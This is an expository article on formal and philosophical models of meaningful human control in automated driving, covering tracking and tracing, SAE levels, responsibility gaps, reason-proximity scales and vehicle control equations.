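# Formal models of meaningful human control in automated driving

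## The driving task and who controls it

An automated vehicle is under meaningful human control when it responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and at least one suitable person can answer for what it does. Philosophers call the first condition tracking and the second tracing. A reason here is a consideration for or against a driving action, such as safety, arriving on time or obeying a rule. Tracing requires that the vehicle's behaviour lead back to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. From 2017 a group of engineers, philosophers and psychologists at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands applied it to cars, and they and others have since tried to express it mathematically, as scores, constraints and tests that an engineer could use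 on a real vehicle.

Neither condition requires anyone to hold the steering wheel. Meaningful human control therefore differs from control as engineers ordinarily understand it, but the formal models build on the engineers' notion.

### The feedback loop

A control engineer treats a driver, or a machine that replaces one, as part of a feedback loop. The loop has a goal, a controlled object, a sensor that measures how far the object is from the goal, a controller that works out a correction, and an actuator that applies it. The sensor then measures the object's response, and the loop repeats. In a lane-keeping system, the goal is the middle of the lane, the controlled object is the car, the sensor is a camera that detects the painted lines, the controller is a program, and the actuator is an electric motor in the steering.

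A much simplified lane-keeping controller points the car back towards the middle of the lane at an angle of k·y, where y is the car's distance from the middle in metres and k is a number that the engineer chooses. At speed v, y then shrinks at a rate of v·k·y. Suppose that k = 0.02 and a gust of wind pushes a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) 0.4 metres off the middle. The controller sets an angle of 0.008 radians, about half a degree, and the car moves back at 0.2 metres per second at first. The correction weakens as the error shrinks, so the offset halves about every 1.4 seconds, and about five centimetres remain after four seconds. A larger k brings the car back sooner, but sensing and steering take time in a real car, so a very large k makes it overshoot and weave.

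A human driver closes the same control loop with eyes, brain and arms, and replacing the human with a program does not change the loop's structure. But the loop does not show where its goal came from. Someone at the carmaker chose the middle of the lane as the target, and could have chosen a line slightly further from passing lorries. That person, the road authority that painted the markings, and the driver who switched the system on all influence where the car goes without steering it.

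### Strategic, tactical and operational driving

Traffic researchers commonly divide the driving task into three levels, following the psychologist John Michon's 1985 paper *A critical view of driver behavior models*. At the strategic level, a person decides whether to travel, by what means, along which route, and how much time and money to spend. The tactical level covers manoeuvres that take seconds, such as overtaking, turning at a junction or accepting a gap in oncoming traffic. At the operational level, the driver steers, brakes and accelerates from moment to moment, mostly by habit. In *Traffic and Safety*, the introduction to his selected papers on the subject, Michon describes the aim as a coherent model of the driving task. He pursued it into the early 1990s in a European project on electronic co-drivers, systems that would inform, advise and warn the driver and, in some critical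 circumstances, intervene.

Each level sets goals for the one below. A driver who wants to arrive by nine (strategic) decides to overtake a tractor (tactical), which gives the steering a new target lane (operational). The U.S. Department of Transportation describes driver models with the same nesting, in which an inner loop controls the vehicle and an outer loop handles the strategic reasons for the trip. Researchers have not agreed on a complete model of driving, and the three levels are best treated as an outline of the task. They matter for human control because a person can lose all operational control and still keep strategic control.

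### The SAE levels of automation

Michon's levels classify parts of the driving task, whereas the better-known scale from 0 to 5 classifies automation features by how much of the task they perform and what they leave to a person. The scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International and usually called J3016. It covers what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, which is roughly Michon's operational and tactical levels together. An earlier edition, SAE International's *J3016* (2016), expressly excludes strategic decisions such as whether, when and where to travel, so on this definition even a Level 5 car would get its destination from someone else.

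From Level 3 upwards, the operational design domain also becomes important. This is the range of roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which an automated driving system is designed to work. One system's domain might be motorways in dry weather below 60 km/h, while another's might be a mapped part of a city at any hour.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who must be ready to take over | Example |
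|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | The driver is already driving | Car with warnings and emergency braking only |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver, at any time | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2, partial automation | System does both | Driver | Driver, at any time | Cruise control combined with lane centring |
| 3, conditional automation | System, within its domain | System | Person in the driver's seat, when the system issues a request | Traffic-jam system on a motorway |
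| 4, high automation | System, within its domain | System | Nobody, since the system can stop the car safely | Driverless taxi in part of a city |
| 5, full automation | System, on any road a person could drive | System | Nobody | No product yet |

Between Levels 2 and 3, the job of watching the road passes from the driver to the system. According to *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the US car industry's association, a Level 2 driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". A Level 3 driver may look away but must respond when the system requests a takeover, in which control passes from the automation to the driver. SAE International notes that the ability to drive is distinct from the ability to cope when driving is no longer possible, and that a Level 3 system may have the first without the second.

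The difference between Levels 3 and 4 is clearer from the passenger's point of view. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* sorts trips by what the person on board may have to do, and distinguishes driving "in order to maintain safety" from driving to reach the destination. On a Level 3 trip, safety may depend on the person. If a Level 4 car reaches the edge of its domain, the person may have to drive to finish the trip, but the car can come to a safe stop even if everyone on board is asleep.

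A system can have a lower SAE level than another and still be more capable. SAE's own early summary, *Automated Driving*, describes the levels as "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". Tesla offers its most advanced system at Level 2 on nearly any road. Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 system that worked only in motorway traffic jams at up to 64 km/h, and in January 2026 dropped it in favour of a forthcoming Level 2 product. The Tesla system can perform far more kinds of manoeuvre, but it is classed at the lower level because the driver has to supervise all of them.

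### Responsible for a car that someone else's software drives

At Level 2, a driver may go an hour without steering or using the pedals, but the driver's legal position hardly changes. In *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (法治日报, Legal Daily, November 2026), a panel of lawyers explains that under Chinese law, if a Level 2 system runs a red light, the driver gets the fine and the penalty points, and no provision exists for passing them on to the carmaker.

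Sometimes that is plainly fair. The same panel discusses a man who drove off drunk one night in September 2025, switched on the Level 2 system, defeated its driver monitoring with an illegal attachment, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. About twenty minutes later, the car stopped in the road near his destination. The court convicted him of dangerous driving, reasoning that a driver who activates an assistance system is still performing the driving task.

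A driver can watch the road attentively and still brake too late. Suppose that she is on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with the Level 2 system on. The van in front changes lane and reveals a stationary lorry 100 metres ahead. If she were driving by herself, she would brake after about one second. She would travel 30 metres in that time and another 56 while braking hard (at 8 metres per second squared), stopping 14 metres short of the lorry. But the system has braked for obstacles hundreds of times before, so she waits for it to brake again, and another second passes before she realises that it will not. She then has only 40 metres left to brake, and she hits the lorry at about 58 km/h.

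She may not be to blame for that second, since she was watching, as the manual told her to, and her expectation rested on long experience. The engineers may also have tested the system carefully and had no sign that it would miss this lorry in this light, and the regulator may have approved a car that met every requirement. If so, the crash falls into a responsibility gap: no person can fairly be held responsible for the harm, although it seems that someone should be. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised this problem in 2004 for machines that learn, whose makers can neither fully predict nor fully control what they will do. Later writers have pointed out that there may also be nobody who can explain the crash to the victims, or nobody who regards preventing the next one as their job.

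Some philosophers doubt that such gaps are real or new. They can argue that the driver accepted a known risk when she switched the system on, and that the law can always name someone to pay. Courts and insurers do settle such cases, but that does not show whether the person named had a fair chance to prevent the harm. The answer depends on facts about time, attention and machine behaviour, which are the kinds of facts a mathematical model can represent.

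At Level 4 there may be no driver. A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses only the destination, though remote staff sometimes help the car. According to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Alphabet's taxi company Waymo reported 161,824 stops in California between July and September 2026 in which remote staff helped a car, or about four for every hundred rides. The SAE table does not settle whether a remote assistant who helps briefly controls the car in any morally relevant sense.

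### Automated driving in late 2026

Most new passenger cars in China, the world's largest car market, now have Level 2 systems. Guo Shougang, a department head at the industry ministry, told reporters on 27 July that the share so far in 2026 was 70.5%, according to 张 (2026), *工信部：2026年我国L2级组合驾驶辅助功能乘用车渗透率达到70.5%*. Guo put the share with navigation assistance, which also follows a set route under the driver's supervision, at 34.2%. Between January and July 2025, the Level 2 share was 62.6%, or 7.76 million cars sold, according to ministry data in China Services Info's *Draft standards for driver assistance tech a milestone*. These figures cover only new cars, so the share of all cars on the road is lower, and they don't measure how often drivers switch the systems on. Level 3 has barely begun in China. The ministry licensed the first two models in December 2025, for pilots in designated parts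 of Beijing and Chongqing, according to 法治日报.

Driverless taxi services have grown quickly from a small base. Waymo operates in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 357,000 a week and about 50% more than a year earlier, according to state regulator data reported by Hubbard. The research firm Sacra puts the company's total at more than 500,000 trips a week in early November. Waymo's fleet has only about 4,000 cars, though the company reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In seven months of 2025, China sold almost 2,000 times as many Level 2 cars as Waymo has taxis. For now, then, the person whose control is in doubt is much more often a driver supervising the car than a passenger with no controls.

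### Uses for a formal model

A model of human control could help engineers design a vehicle. They have to decide, for example, how strongly the steering motor should resist the driver's hands, or how much room the car should leave a cyclist when the passenger is late. A model can turn the requirement to "respond to human reasons" into a quantity that the car's software computes and acts on many times a second.

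A regulator evaluating a finished vehicle, or a buyer comparing two, may have no access to the software. A model for this purpose therefore has to work from what an outsider can observe: the car's path, its speed and the driver's behaviour. It also needs a scale on which two cars can score differently.

Assigning responsibility after a crash is even harder, because it depends on events that did not happen. In the case of the stationary lorry, an investigator would want to know what would have happened if the driver had braked a second earlier, the system had sounded a warning, or the carmaker had limited the system's operating speed. The investigator would also want to know which of the people involved could reasonably have known to act. An average over a million trips might serve the regulator well, but it would be almost no help in answering these questions.

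## When human control counts as meaningful

Engineers need a definition of human control before they can measure it in a vehicle, but the phrase "meaningful human control" had no detailed definition for its first five years. Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 coined it in 2013, when he called on the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. He wanted meaningful human control over each attack. By 2014 the phrase was a central theme of United Nations talks, according to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025).

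The vagueness of the term "meaningful human control" helped it spread. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that a government needs no technical knowledge to understand the demand, which gave diplomats a common language. In a briefing paper for the 2016 UN talks, Roff and Moyes treated the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that states still had to define the concept together. They also suggested some elements, which Project Ploughshares lists in *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*: predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and mechanisms for accountability.

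Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft, set out to replace the placeholder "meaningful human control" with conditions that designers of cars as well as weapons could work to. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* builds its two conditions, tracking and tracing, from existing theories of moral responsibility and knowledge.

### Tracking

Philosophers had long asked how people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, such as upbringing or brain chemistry. In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered that responsibility requires a kind of control they called guidance control. The process that leads a person to act must respond to reasons, meaning that in a wide enough range of circumstances the person would recognise a strong reason and act on it. The process must also be the person's own. For example, an agoraphobic man lacks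 guidance control over staying in if he sees someone in trouble across the street and knows that he should help, but cannot make himself leave the house.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this test not just to a brain but to the whole process behind an action, which can include a vehicle, its software, its displays, the road and other people. To explain how such a system could respond to reasons, they borrow the idea of tracking, which Robert Nozick used in 1981 to define knowledge. In their example, a viewer leaves a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal to make coffee, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final between the same two men. Federer does go on to win, so the viewer's belief is true as well as well supported. It still isn't knowledge, because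 the viewer would have believed the same if Federer had lost.

A car can be right by luck in the same way. Let R be a reason, say that a cyclist ahead is wobbling, and let A be an action, say leaving an extra metre when overtaking. The car tracks R only if two statements are true:

- R □→ A: if the cyclist were wobbling, the car would leave the extra metre.
- ¬R □→ ¬A: if the cyclist were not wobbling, and nothing else called for the extra metre, the car would not leave it.

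The symbol □→ stands for "if this were so, that would be so". In ordinary logic, an "if-then" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a car that had never met a wobbling cyclist would pass automatically. □→ is stricter because it also covers situations that have not occurred. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the difference with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly. It had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

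A vehicle has to track both the facts around it and people's reasons, and either can change without the other. If a passenger has just had back surgery, the reason to brake gently is stronger even though the road hasn't changed. In the 2018 definition, a system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive" to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, however many layers of software and machinery separate the human from the effect. The system does not have to be infallible, but the definition does not specify how reliable it must be for its purpose, so someone has to decide that.

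### Tracing

A drunk driver who hits someone may be unable to control the car at that moment. We still hold him responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. His responsibility traces back to that earlier choice. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

Responsibility for what a complex machine does must often be traced through several people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airline pilots, who normally defer to a collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency. Pilots cannot study the system then, so they have a duty to check it beforehand. But their check relies on the work of engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them was careless, that person may be responsible. Designers also have a duty to build the system so that its users can find out what it will and won't do.

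The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know how limited a weapon is but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The organisation has the necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility, but there is still a responsibility gap because no one person has both.

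### Why steering is neither enough nor required

The argument that operational control is not sufficient for meaningful control runs as follows:

1. Control over a vehicle is meaningful only if the vehicle responds to the relevant reasons and a suitable person can answer for what it does.
2. A person can steer and brake a vehicle without having the time, information or mental capacity to take those reasons into account.
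3. Unless something else in the system takes them into account, the vehicle then fails to respond to them.
4. So a person can have operational control without meaningful control.

A critic can reject the first premise, which is the definition itself, but the second is hard to deny. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a description of an operator "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Such an operator is present and causes the outcome but exercises no judgement. They also note that criminal liability usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so naming an operator as the responsible person may be unfair and may also fail in court.

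A separate argument concludes that operational control is not necessary:

1. People are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own.
2. That process can run through machines and other people, and can take a long time.
3. So a vehicle can respond to the reasons of people who set its rules in advance, and those people can understand the vehicle and accept responsibility for it.
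4. So control can be meaningful although nobody is steering.

The dispute here is about the second premise. In the weapons debate, Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. M. Roorda replies that commanders keep control if they follow a proper targeting procedure before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle but doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander may be unable to judge the weapon's sensors, software and surroundings together.

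The second premise seems easier to defend for road traffic than for warfare. A traffic engineer who keeps a pedestrian light green long enough for slow walkers influences every car that stops there, even while she is asleep. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) applies the same idea to city streets and proposes keeping people in control while giving drivers as small an operational role as possible.

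A driver may rest her hands on the wheel of a Level 2 car firmly enough to satisfy its sensor while she thinks about work. She has operational control, because the car would slow at once if she pressed the brake. But if neither she nor the car's sensors detect a stationary lorry ahead, the tracking condition fails, because nothing in the system responds to her reason to avoid a crash. The tracing condition depends on what she could have known. In an ordinary car, the crash would trace back to her because everyone knows that daydreaming at the wheel is dangerous. In the Level 2 car, she has learned the opposite from hundreds of uneventful hours. The crash still traces to her if her training put her in a position to understand the risk. Otherwise, it may trace to nobody if the maker understood the risk but regarded it as hers alone because she had accepted the terms and conditions.

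A driverless taxi that follows well-chosen rules does better on tracking. It goes where the passenger wants, obeys traffic law and gives cyclists the room its designers thought right, and it adjusts when the destination, the law or the cyclist's position changes. Nobody on board has operational control. Tracing is less certain. A software engineer might know that the taxi misreads temporary road markings but regard the decision to send it out as the operations manager's. The manager might accept responsibility for that decision but believe that the taxi can handle roadworks. Then, as with the weapon, no one person both knows about the flaw and accepts responsibility for the decision, however good the taxi's rules are.

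Suppose a passenger wants to take the coast road because her son gets sick on the motorway. The car takes it, but only because an error in its map shows the motorway as closed. It would have taken the coast road even if she had wanted the motorway, so it does not track her reason. A record of the trip would not reveal this; one would have to change her request and see what the car does.

### The proximity scale of reasons

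The 2018 account requires only that the reasons be human, but doesn't specify whose. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, offer a way to order the candidates. They focus on dual-mode vehicles, which a person can either drive or hand over to automation.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio begin with Michon's three levels and find them too undemanding as a theory of control. A person who has chosen a destination has strategic control in Michon's sense, even if they understand little of what happens next. The levels also apply equally to people and programs, although only people can be morally responsible. So Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turn to the philosophy of action, where Michael Bratman and others distinguish proximal intentions, which concern what to do now, from distal ones, which belong to longer plans. Joseph Raz added that rules and norms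 can also be reasons for action. A single movement usually has several explanations of this kind. A car steers right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, get home, have an early night and do well at work the next day.

| Position on the scale | Example | Who typically holds the reason | Michon's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most proximal | Brake now | Driver | Operational |
| Fairly proximal | Overtake the tractor | Driver | Tactical |
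| Fairly distal | Get home safely by nine | Driver or passenger | Strategic |
| Most distal | Help the victims of a crash | Legislator, society | None |

The scale is continuous, and it is divided into rows only for convenience. A reason is more distal if it is further from the vehicle's action in time and more complex, meaning that it affects the action only through simpler reasons. Only the relative order of reasons matters, so although someone on Earth steering a rover on Mars waits about 14 minutes for it to respond, the wish to avoid a crater is still more proximal than the plan to explore. A white paper from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF adds designers and policymakers to the scale. It places legislation and the operational design domain at the distal end, and settings such as a low maximum speed or a larger following distance closer to the vehicle.

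Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to analyse a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver. The car responded well to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. It did not respond to his more distal reason, which was to arrive alive. Its sensors failed to recognise the lorry. Earlier in the trip, it had also failed to detect that he was in no position to step in, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane. This analysis suggests that the remedy is better automation, since in their view more human intervention does not always mean more meaningful control.

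They also sketch a policy that such a car might follow:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

In the first story, Lucy insists on driving herself home through thick fog. The car lets her until there is a wreck in her lane. Her intention to go straight on then conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the car steers around the wreck. In the second story, John passes the same wreck on autopilot, sees that he ought to help and decides not to. His car disables his control of the pedals and wheel, pulls over and tells him to get out, because the duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

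John's story shows a weakness in the policy, which gives the most distal reason a veto even though a more distal reason isn't necessarily a weightier one. A government's aim of cutting emissions is about as distal as its aim of saving lives, and nearly every trip in a petrol car conflicts with the aim of cutting emissions. Taken literally, the first rule would forbid those trips. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present the rules only as an example, and say that other policies could give more weight to the driver's freedom. Any of those policies would need information about how strong each reason is and how badly an action would frustrate it, which the scale does not contain.

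### Four properties to design for

Tracking and tracing are conditions on a whole system, and they don't tell an engineer what to build. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) worked from the two conditions to four properties that a development team can check.

A system should have an explicit moral operational design domain and stay inside it. An ordinary operational design domain describes where a vehicle can drive. The moral version adds where and how it ought to drive, given the reasons of everyone affected. A car may be technically able to pass a school at 50 km/h just as the children come out, but that would be outside its moral domain. To set the boundaries, designers have to find out which reasons are at stake, for example through interviews and workshops. These reasons might include safety, shorter journeys and independence for older people,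 and they can conflict. Software can enforce some of the boundaries, for instance by keeping a vehicle within a mapped area. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that the moral boundaries will stay blurred, so people must be able to decide whether the system may cross them.

The people and the machine should also have compatible representations of the situation and of each other's abilities. This fails, for example, when a driver believes the automation is in control while the automation operates as if the driver were. Designers must decide how detailed the machine's representation should be. For a pedestrian, it might include only position and direction, or also age and likely intention.

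Next, people need enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Authority is how far an agent's input is allowed to determine what the vehicle does. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt an ordering from the engineer Frank Flemisch and colleagues:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over a task they cannot perform, or responsibility for a task over which they have no authority. The motorway driver who braked too late for the stationary lorry 100 metres ahead had full authority, since the car would have obeyed the brake at any time, and the law would hold her responsible. But at 108 km/h she had only about a second and a half to react, and she took two seconds because she expected the system to brake. Her authority therefore exceeded her ability. The carmaker could have corrected this mismatch in this case by limiting the system to 97 km/h.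 At that speed, the car would have travelled about 54 metres during her two-second reaction and another 45 while braking, stopping just short of the lorry.

Finally, there should be explicit links between the machine's actions and people's decisions. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system's design or use should know at the time that they are responsible for it. An investigator should also be able to start from an outcome and identify the decisions that led to it. This requires records of design choices, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that it may demand more than the original tracing condition.

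### Whose reasons, and which kind

Suppose that a passenger is late, a cyclist wants more room, and the driver behind wants everyone to hurry up. Tracking requires the car to respond to the relevant reasons, but doesn't say which should prevail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and they regard deciding which reasons are relevant as a moral and political choice. People who agree on the definition can still disagree about whether a given car meets it. For road traffic, they propose in outline that a car should obey all the rules set by the public authority and some unwritten conventions, but perhaps not an individual driver's private reading of them.

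Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that cases in which the reasons do not settle what to do are a problem for both the tracking and tracing conditions. For example, a car behind a parked delivery van might pull out and make an oncoming driver slow down a little, or wait and hold up the traffic behind it. If the reasons are evenly balanced, they cannot explain why the car does one and not the other. If the choice depends on some accident of the software, no person made or understood it. Designers can partly address this by choosing a tie-breaking rule in advance and recording who chose it, so that the car's choice can be traced to a person.

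Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, raises the more basic difficulty that the word "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is a state of mind, typically a belief together with a desire, that leads someone to act. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who is mistaken can have a motivating reason to do one thing and a normative reason to do another. Lucy wants to drive straight on because she believes that the lane is clear, which is a motivating reason. The wreck in the fog is a normative reason to steer around it, whether or not she knows about it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write mostly of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is the wrong kind. An addict still acts on motivating reasons, but she has lost the ability to respond to the good reasons for stopping. If the theory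 of meaningful control gets its plausibility from theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, it has to use normative reasons as they do.

That creates a problem for the theory's other purpose, which is to find out who is responsible:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in this, because the people whose reasons the system tracks are in control of it.
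3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part.
4. So the account is incompatible with moral theories on which all normative reasons are agent-neutral.

An agent-neutral reason is a reason for anyone in the same circumstances. Under classical utilitarianism, everyone should maximise happiness, so all reasons are agent-neutral. If the cyclist's safety is a reason for the operator, it is also a reason for the designer and the passenger, so tracking that reason does not link the taxi to any one of them in particular.

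Defenders could reject agent-neutral theories, but those are widely held. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then need a new justification for the whole approach. Veluwenkamp prefers to drop the second premise, so that tracking only requires the system to respond to the right reasons and facts, and tracing alone determines who is responsible. This looks like the best option, but it has a drawback. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack. They say the weapon satisfies tracking because it responds to the commander's bad reasons. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the weapon fails tracking and so is no longer under meaningful human control, although the commander is still responsible through tracing.

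The choice between motivating and normative reasons also affects measurement. If researchers ask drivers what they want and compare the answers with what the car does, they are measuring how the car responds to motivating reasons. To measure how it responds to normative reasons, they need a defensible view of what the car ought to do, and drivers' answers are at most evidence for that view.

### Control, or only good behaviour

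Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that tracking, if it just means doing what the good reasons favour, is different from control. In one example, Wood sets an office thermostat to 72 °F (22 °C). A colleague whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous is coming to visit, which is a moral reason to turn up the heating. The thermostat cannot detect this reason, but it is still under Wood's control, and if the colleague falls ill, Wood is at fault for forgetting. In Wood's view, people control such devices by setting limits in advance. A soldier whose anti-tank weapon cannot distinguish a tank from a bulldozer can still use it responsibly by keeping it away from building sites.

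This is a good objection to the idea that every device must recognise moral reasons for itself, but it is less damaging to the 2018 account, in which the system that has to respond includes the people and the surroundings. Wood and the thermostat together could have responded to the colleague's illness, and on most days they would have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept limits set in advance, saying that a car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists could arguably be under meaningful human control if it has a separate lane where it will never meet them. Critics object that no car is clever enough to recognise reasons, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that much of the recognising can be done by people or built into the design.

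Wood and the 2018 account differ on who has control when something unexpected happens inside the limits. Suppose a child climbs a fence into the separate lane. Wood would say that the people who set the limits still have control, and would ask whether they were careful enough. On the 2018 account, if neither the car nor anyone else can respond to the child, the system is not under meaningful control at that moment, even if everyone was careful. Wood's question is more useful for assigning blame, but the 2018 account is more informative for deciding whether to open the lane, because it identifies a danger that can exist even when nobody is at fault.

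A car might also learn to be considerate from data that nobody selected for the purpose, and respond to every good reason without any person having intended it. It would then satisfy the tracking condition without being under human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rely on tracing to exclude this case. They compare a system that nobody understands or endorses to a manipulated person, who responds to reasons that are not their own. If one accepts Veluwenkamp's proposal, almost all of the human control in "meaningful human control" has to come from tracing.

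### Too many meanings

Each word in "meaningful human control" has several possible meanings. The human might be the driver, the designer, the government or a cyclist the car overtakes. Control might apply to the car's movements, the data it learned from, or the decision to allow it on the road. "Meaningful" could describe the control or the person who is competent to exercise it.

Liu and Xu define meaningful human control partly by people's ability to intervene effectively when a system goes wrong. Their main principle for weapons is that humans must have the final say over lethal choices. If the same standard were applied to traffic, a driverless taxi that nobody can override would fail, however good its rules were, though it might pass under the 2018 account. Engineers who follow different accounts could therefore disagree about whether meaningful human control requires a brake pedal.

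Wood replies that the debate has a common core, the relation between people and what the machine does. This is true but too general to settle the question of the brake pedal. According to Wood, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states thought the older phrase too political. The new phrase is no more precise. Engineers can manage the ambiguity if they state which people, which reasons and which kind of control each model covers, so that others can see what a good result would mean.

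### What a formal model has to represent

A model that follows the 2018 account must include more agents than the driver and the machine. Those two are enough to describe who is steering, but the relevant reasons may belong to a passenger, a cyclist or a legislator, and the person who can be held responsible for the car's behaviour may be an engineer who has never been in it.

The model also needs a list of reasons, each linked to the people who hold it. It should specify whether each reason is something a person wants or a fact that counts in favour of an action. The proximity scale can put the reasons in order, but the model needs another quantity to represent their strength, or it will run into the problem of the petrol car that never leaves the garage. Later models use numerical scores for strength.

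Responsiveness is harder to represent because it concerns what would happen in other circumstances. Two cars might each overtake a hundred cyclists who are riding steadily, and leave every one of them 1.5 metres. The first car always leaves 1.5 metres, but the second would leave 2.5 metres if a cyclist wobbled. Their records are identical, so a model can tell the cars apart only if it can predict what each would do behind a wobbling cyclist, or if someone runs that test.

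For tracing, the model must represent what particular people know and whether they are aware of their responsibility. Let K(p) mean that person p is in a position to understand the system, and A(p) that p is in a position to understand that others may hold p responsible for it. The condition is then

∃p (K(p) ∧ A(p)),

which means that there is at least one person of whom both are true. It would be a mistake to write ∃p K(p) ∧ ∃q A(q), which requires only that someone understands the system and that someone, possibly somebody else, accepts responsibility. The taxi company with the knowledgeable engineer and the accountable manager satisfies the weaker formula and fails the stronger one. Both K and A can also change with time. A driver may understand her car's limits well on the day she collects it, and much less well after a year in which it has never made a mistake.

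## Driver, vehicle and traffic as one control system

Checking the tracking condition requires predicting what a vehicle would do in situations that have not occurred. Control engineers already model the driver, vehicle and surrounding traffic in the same equations. These models show how soon and how strongly a person would have to act to change what the vehicle does, although they do not represent reasons or responsibility.

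### The state equation

Engineers describe the condition of a system at one moment by a list of numbers called its state. For a car on a motorway, the state x might consist of the car's distance from the middle of the lane, its angle to the lane, its speed and the gap to the vehicle in front. For small changes around a steady speed, the state changes at the rate

dx/dt = A·x + P·p + M·m + T·w.

The matrix A, a table of numbers, describes how the state changes without any input. For example, a car that points slightly to the left drifts to the left. The other three terms represent the separate effects of the driver, the automation and the surrounding traffic. The driver's input p is what her hands and feet do, and the matrix P converts it into changes in the state. The matrix M does the same for the automation's input m. The last input, w, describes the traffic, such as the speed of the van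 in front. If the van slows by 1 metre per second, the term T·w makes the gap shrink by an extra metre every second until the driver or the automation responds.

Published models of shared steering include less than this. In *Shared lateral control with on-line adaptation of the automation degree* (2020), the driver and an electronic co-pilot both apply torque to the steering column, so P and M are the same matrix. The only outside disturbance is a side wind in that model and road curvature in *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025). Neither state equation has a term for other vehicles.

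According to *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020), the steering wheel's motion depends on the sum of three torques, from the driver's hands, the guidance motor and the tyres. If the driver applies 3 newton metres to the left and the motor applies 3 to the right, the wheel moves as if neither had acted. An investigator with only a recording of the wheel's angle could not tell that the two torques had opposed each other. Designers can also change which input prevails by weighting the two differently.

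### The vehicle

The simplest useful model of a car is the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) gives the equations as follows:

- dX/dt = v·cos(ψ + β)
- dY/dt = v·sin(ψ + β)
- dψ/dt = (v/l_r)·sin β
- dv/dt = a
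- β = arctan( l_r/(l_f + l_r) · tan δ )

X and Y are the car's position on a map, ψ is the direction in which it points, v is its speed and a is its acceleration. δ is the angle of the front wheel, and l_f and l_r are the distances from the car's centre of mass to the front and rear axles. β is the angle between the direction in which the car points and the direction in which its centre of mass moves, which differ in a bend.

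For a car with both distances equal to 1.4 metres, travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), turning the front wheels by one degree makes β half a degree. The car then changes direction by about 9 degrees per second, and its sideways acceleration is 3.9 metres per second squared.

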